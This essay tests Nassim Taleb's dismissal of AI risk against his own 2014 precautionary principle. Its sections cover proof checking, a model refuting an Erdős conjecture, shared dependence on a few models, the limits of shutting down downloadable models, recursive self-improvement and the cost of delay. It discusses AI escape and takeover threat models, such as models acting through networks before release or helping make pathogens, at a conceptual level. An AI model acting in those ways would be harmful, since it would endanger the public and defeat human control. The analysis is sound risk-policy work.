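If a model gets a ten-hour task right 60% of the time, it is worth using when checking its work takes less than six hours. This assumes that the check catches every mistake. If one missed error could do great harm, such as in a drug dose, the hours saved may not be worth the risk, and Taleb's caution makes more sense.

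### What a proof checker does

In mathematics, proof-checking programs such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Lean rejects invented references because a step can cite only theorems that Lean has already accepted or that the author has openly listed as assumptions.

Without such a check, models had the same trouble in mathematics as elsewhere. Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* reports that mathematicians tried language models on ten research problems and found that several models "hallucinated whole papers, and cited them". A mathematician who has the check can tolerate any number of mistakes from the model. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) observed in February that people who trust their proof checkers were happily letting language models write the proofs. He pointed to textbook proofs that a model had translated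 for HOL Light, a checker that has withstood especially intense audits.

This reverses Taleb's verdict, since people can now rely on a proof without knowing the subject well enough to follow it. Hila (2026), in *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem*, treats that as a separate problem, in which knowledge is reliably true but nobody needs to understand it to use it.

Some expertise is still necessary, because Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about, or whether its assumptions are true. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and the company Logical Intelligence translated the argument into Lean. Lean verified that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem of number theory, but the translation assumed the theorem itself, whose proof runs to more than 100 pages. The gap did no damage because mathematicians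 accept the theorem, but it takes mathematical expertise to know that.

History and law have no equivalent. Logic alone can't establish that Carathéodory represented the Ottoman Empire, so somebody has to consult the records. Software can confirm that a court case exists, but deciding whether the case supports the argument requires interpretation. When Magesh and colleagues tested commercial AI tools for legal research in 2024, the tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries, even though they drew on databases of real cases.

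### Do models only repeat the consensus?

Taleb's boldest claim is about discovery. He told Walker that ChatGPT is "designed to tell you what makes sense", which he considers the reverse of scientific research. He argues, as he does about business, that if an idea makes sense, somebody else has already had it, so the money and the insight lie in things people did not think of. He allowed that a model might stumble on an insight through a random mistake, or that somebody might modify ChatGPT to say only what makes no sense, which he said "would hit one day".

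Some evidence still supported him in early 2026. The models completely solved two of the ten research problems in the Columbia account, the two closest to something already in the literature.

The Erdős result is harder to reconcile with his claim, because the consensus was wrong and the model departed from it. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one fixed distance apart. On a large square grid with spacing 1, each point has four others at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. At distance 5, each point has twelve others, four straight along the grid and eight diagonally (because 5² = 3² + 4²), which makes about 6n pairs. With larger grids and well-chosen distances, the number of pairs per point keeps rising, though very slowly. Erdős believed that nobody could do essentially better, but the model found a construction that does. It was a general model,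 not one built for this problem, and some people have suggested that Erdős's authority had sent human mathematicians in the wrong direction (The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*).

More such results followed. By August, according to *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026), language models had begun to refute long-standing conjectures and to solve long-open problems with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

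Taleb's account leaves out the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts at each, and training raises the probability of whatever led to a correct answer. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose model sent Nvidia's shares down in January 2025, published details of the method that month. This training alone raised the score of one of its models from 15.6% to 71% on a mathematics competition for American school students.

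In an idealised version, training changes the probability of an answer y from P(y) to

P′(y) = P(y) · e^(r(y)/b) / Z

where r(y) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, b sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier habits, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that the model gives the usual answer to some problem 90% of the time, and that this answer is wrong. The right one has a probability of 10%. With b at 0.2, the factor for a correct answer is e^5, or about 148, and the right answer ends up at 94%. How many people believe the usual answer no longer matters, because the reward depends only on the check.

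The model must have some chance of finding the right idea, because repeated attempts can't produce an answer whose probability is zero. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, then 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The same arithmetic turns a small repeated risk into ruin. A failed attempt uses some computing time and the checker discards it, while a success may settle a problem that people have worked on for decades. Taleb has long recommended bets like this, with small known losses and a large possible gain. His remark about random mistakes was closer to the truth than his conclusion.

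Taleb's claim that models do not look for exceptions has failed in mathematics. A defender could answer that a theorem is not yet an insight, but that would not address whether models look for exceptions. The defender could cite Collas, who argues that theorems and refutations were always by-products of mathematics and that its real product is human understanding.

Taleb's claim holds up better where no program can check the answers. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), gave open-ended requests to dozens of language models and found that different companies' models gave strikingly similar replies. When 25 models were asked many times for a metaphor about time, they mostly described it as a river or a weaver. Someone who asks a model for a business idea that nobody else has had should expect the same problem. The market tests such ideas, but each test takes years and a lot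 of money, so no developer can run a million of them to train a model.

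## Whether Taleb's principle covers AI

In his 2024 interview with Walker, Taleb declined to apply the precautionary principle to AI. He saw no reason to stop a technology that cannot reproduce itself, "given a robot cannot climb stairs". He called a takeover by a colony of robots "a stretch of the imagination" and added that anyone can shut down a computer, after which it no longer affects people's lives. He found it strange that people who had not understood the threat from genetically modified crops were "now obsessing over AI".

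Walker replied that most people who worry about AI do not think it needs robots. They are concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. "Okay, then let's see if it can do that," Taleb said. If it could, he said, "Let's worry about it. Then you put constraints." He does not think anyone can constrain research ahead of time, whether on AI or on modified crops.

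He has not withdrawn this answer in his reported remarks since then. The OECD's *Nassim Taleb Warns of Potential Market Crash and Bankruptcies* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, classifies the harm in his February 2026 warning as economic. 金融界 reported that in October he compared the AI boom to the early internet bubble and called innovation in AI highly unpredictable. He meant that investors cannot pick the winners, but if AI is that unpredictable, nobody can be sure what it won't do.

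### The 2014 test, point by point

Besides spread and irreversibility, Taleb and colleagues treat interconnected causes, top-down engineering and a short track record as signs of a risk of ruin. AI has most of these features.

| Question | AI in late 2026 | Does it favor precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Can harm spread? | Software copies itself across networks, and AI models now operate other software | Yes |
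| Can people undo it? | A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that others have downloaded | Partly |
| Do many users depend on the same few models? | More than a billion people use AI, and a handful of companies supply most of it | Yes |
| Is it engineered from the top down? | A company trains one model and can release it worldwide in a day | Yes |
| How long is its record? | Four years since ChatGPT appeared | Yes |
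| Could the harm amount to ruin? | Experts disagree | Unsettled |

Shared dependence is the clearest of these. Taleb told the podcaster Ferriss (2023) that one large nuclear reactor is far more dangerous than ten small ones, because the small ones are unlikely to blow up at the same time. If ten independent systems each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10^20. If they are ten copies of one model with the same fault, that chance can be as high as 1 in 100. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and delayed operations in hospitals. The failure did not involve AI, and engineers repaired the damage, but the update reached all those machines because their owners had bought the same product.

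Taleb's remark about shutting down computers is weaker. He told Walker that an AI "can't hit the water" because it is down in the computer, but computers also run waterworks. In November 2023 hackers took over a controller at a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Workers switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing, so turning off the machine worked there. This works when people notice the problem in time, agree on what to do and can manage without the machine. A model that anyone can download, such as the one DeepSeek released in January 2025, can't be shut down this way because nobody knows where all the copies are. A modified plant that has crossed with its wild relatives is hard to remove for the same reason.

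The claim about stairs was wrong when he made it. Honda's P2 robot climbed stairs in 1996, and since 2020 Boston Dynamics has sold a four-legged robot that routinely climbs them. Taleb may have meant that robots cannot build and repair themselves without people, which is still true. However, his principle has never required that ability. Bank failures spread through loans, and carbon dioxide warms the whole planet without reproducing.

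The remaining question is whether AI could cause ruin, the point on which the case against modified crops was weakest. The case against AI must also show that ruinous harm could spread, not just that the technology could. Even without robots or recursive self-improvement, an AI model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The pathogen would then spread as pandemics do, and shutting down the computer would not stop it. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic had not found that the model could do this, and even a pandemic much worse than Covid-19 could fall short of ruin. Still, this route to systemic harm is more definite than any described for modified crops.

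### Waiting to see

In his reply about self-improvement, "let's see if it can do that", Taleb recommends waiting for evidence, which he and his colleagues reject where ruin is possible. He also puts the burden of proof on the people who are worried. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Hunt and Yampolskiy, 2023) puts it on the companies, which is closer to the 2014 principle than Taleb's reply.

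His other rules lead to the same conclusion. Earlier in the interview he told Walker that people should assume fat tails unless they know enough about a process to rule out extreme outcomes. Biology rules out a person 500 kilometres tall, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the limits of AI. He also told Ferriss that someone who is unsure of a pilot's skills should take another plane.

The blogger Scott Alexander calls the opposite attitude the safe uncertainty fallacy. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, he criticises the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody could foresee the effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and that people were right to go ahead with fire anyway. Alexander objects to concluding "it will be fine" from "nobody can predict this". Taleb does not quite do that, since he is willing to add constraints later, which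 is reasonable if there will be enough time to add them.

The time left to act would depend on whether each round of research gets faster. Suppose that AI systems take over AI research and need 12 months to produce the first new generation. If each later generation takes half as long as the one before, all the later ones together take only another 12 months. If each takes 90% as long, they take nine years. If each takes at least as long as the last, because discoveries get harder or experiments need more chips, there is no such deadline. No real process could fit endless generations into a year, but the sum shows how fast the time could run out. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026. Waiting would leave enough time for a law like that if each generation took 90% as long as the one before,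 but not if each took half as long.

Taleb told Ferriss that he was at first sceptical of the Covid-19 vaccines but accepted them after about a billion doses, because even a slow-acting harm would by then have shown up early in some of the people vaccinated. This reasoning works for harms that strike people separately, as a vaccine's side effects do. More than a billion people use AI, and such widespread use can similarly reveal how often chatbots give harmful medical advice, but it reveals little about a disaster that would strike everyone at once, because such a disaster has no early victims.

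### Does speculation count as a risk?

Taleb's best defence is that his principle applies only where there is a way for harm to spread, and a chain of guesses does not establish one. Otherwise, anybody could use the principle to stop any technology by imagining a catastrophe. He told Walker that AI had "so many steps to make" before it could live independently like a colony of humans, and that the two of them were "talking speculatively".

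Others shared this view in 2026. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, used a standard formula from risk analysis:

R = H × E × V

Here R is the risk, H the probability of some hazard, E the value of what is exposed to it, and V how vulnerable the exposed thing is. If every future human life is exposed, E is enormous, but Benthall complains that people who warn of extinction name the hazard only as "AI", which is too vague to assess. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and that recursive self-improvement is an idea from the 1960s that lets people discuss disasters without going into technical detail.

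They are right to ask for detail, but Taleb and his colleagues did not ask for it in 2014. They thought it was enough to trace the connections "without determining the specifics of such a risk". In terms of Benthall's formula, they were prepared to act on E and V while H was unknown. If that is enough to justify precaution about genetically modified crops, it is enough for AI, which is at least as connected. If precaution requires a believable account of how the harm would become ruinous, the crops don't qualify, and whether AI does depends on how believable the proposed routes are. Neither standard supports both of Taleb's positions, which are severe limits on the crops and no limits on AI research.

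*Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi's argument for dismissing AI self-improvement altogether. She argues that nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build something smarter than people, because anyone who could would already have built it. Häggström replies that this proves too much, and compares it with a passage from *The Black Swan*. Taleb wrote there that a Stone Age forecaster had to foresee the wheel or miss most of what mattered, but that anyone who could describe a wheel already knew how to make one. By Hattiangadi's reasoning, the forecaster should have concluded that the wheel would never be invented.

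People's inability to describe the steps of recursive self-improvement is no evidence against it, because developers do not specify the operations a model will use. Training finds them. OpenAI built the model that found the construction refuting Erdős's conjecture about distances, although nobody there knew the construction beforehand. This doesn't show that recursive self-improvement will happen.

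How likely must a danger be before people act on it? The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big bang, low bar* (2023), proposes his title as a slogan, to be as familiar as "correlation is not causation". The greater the possible damage, the less probable it has to be for people to take it seriously. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p, it is worth taking when

p > C/L

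A loss a thousand times larger therefore lowers the bar a thousandfold. The bar never reaches zero as long as the loss, L, is finite, so a far-fetched risk can still fall below it. That makes Price's rule easier to apply than the 2014 principle, which treats ruin as an infinite loss. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan also support precaution about AI, but they don't want extreme risks to dominate the discussion. They prefer institutions that reduce AI's current harms and can deal with new ones as people learn about them.

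### When would Taleb's condition be met?

Taleb said he would worry if AI could automate AI research. Newport notes that AI companies say their models will program better versions of themselves, but he thinks superintelligence is many technical innovations away and that making language models larger won't be enough to reach it. Taleb's condition could be met without superintelligence, since AI could take over the research while being no better at it than the people it replaced.

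It would be hard to tell when AI had reached that point. Models learn from published research, so a model that proposes a good method may only be repeating one from its training text. A fair test needs a discovery the model has not seen, and once someone publishes it, testers need another for later models.

Research also doesn't have to become fully automatic before it speeds up. If AI does a share s of the work k times faster and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole runs faster by a factor of

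1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If 90% of research work went ten times faster, research as a whole would go about five times as fast. Models already write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but coding is only part of research, and the other parts, such as choosing which experiments to run, may be the slowest. Anyone who waits for a clear yes or no could therefore miss years of gradual acceleration.

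### Where research ends and release begins

Taleb wants constraints on release but not on research. The distinction made sense for crops, because a plant in a sealed greenhouse cannot cross with its wild relatives. But it sometimes failed even for crops, as when herbicide-tolerant grass in Oregon escaped from trial fields before anyone sold it.

The distinction is even weaker for AI, because a model that can operate software can act through any network its computer is connected to. Testing the model on a connected computer could harm outsiders before anyone releases it.

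OpenAI's safety rules require safeguards during development, not only at release, for any model in their most dangerous category, "critical". In August 2026 the company said it could no longer rule out critical hacking abilities in one of its models, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI. Like Anthropic in its statement about weapons, OpenAI was admitting uncertainty, and ControlAI has an interest in making that sound alarming.

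Taleb could repair his position without calling for an end to research. Biologists study lethal viruses in sealed laboratories, under rules that are stricter for more dangerous viruses. Taleb's principle applies to actions that could cause systemic ruin, and running an experiment is an action. If an experiment can affect the outside world, those who run it should have to show that they can contain it. This requirement would constrain research "ahead of time", which he told Walker nobody could do, but it would leave most research unrestricted.

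### The price of caution

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, argues for costly precaution without giving ruin an infinite cost. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to their lives. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's US GDP per person. If the danger is spread over twenty years, spending about 5% of GDP a year to remove it could be worthwhile. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

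His fuller model allows for uncertainty about how large the risk is and how much of it spending can remove. Most of the cases he tries still justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or around $300 billion for the United States, even if people place no value on future generations. But if no amount of spending made AI safer, the right amount would be zero, however great the danger. That is an argument for delaying or stopping AI, which Taleb's principle allows but a spending budget does not include.

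Delaying AI has dangers too. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach is more afraid that people will fail to build AI than that they will build it, according to Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach*. He thinks supervolcanoes, climate change and humanity's inability to look after its own survival are more likely to kill everyone than a runaway algorithm, unless people use AI to deal with them.

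*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates from how long humans have survived that the risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, or at most roughly 0.07% over ten years. Even if AI could abolish all natural risk at once, a ten-year delay would lower the total risk of extinction as long as it cut the risk from AI by more than 0.07 percentage points.

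Counting ordinary deaths increases the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a delay. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a ten-year delay would cost 6 million lives, the same expected loss as a 0.075% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive. The delay would then have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.15 percentage points in total, or by much less if future generations count. Someone who puts that risk at one in a million has no reason to wait, while someone who puts it at 10% needs only a small improvement in safety to justify the delay. Bach's other dangers, climate change and human folly, are harder to include because their modern forms are too recent for anyone to estimate a rate.
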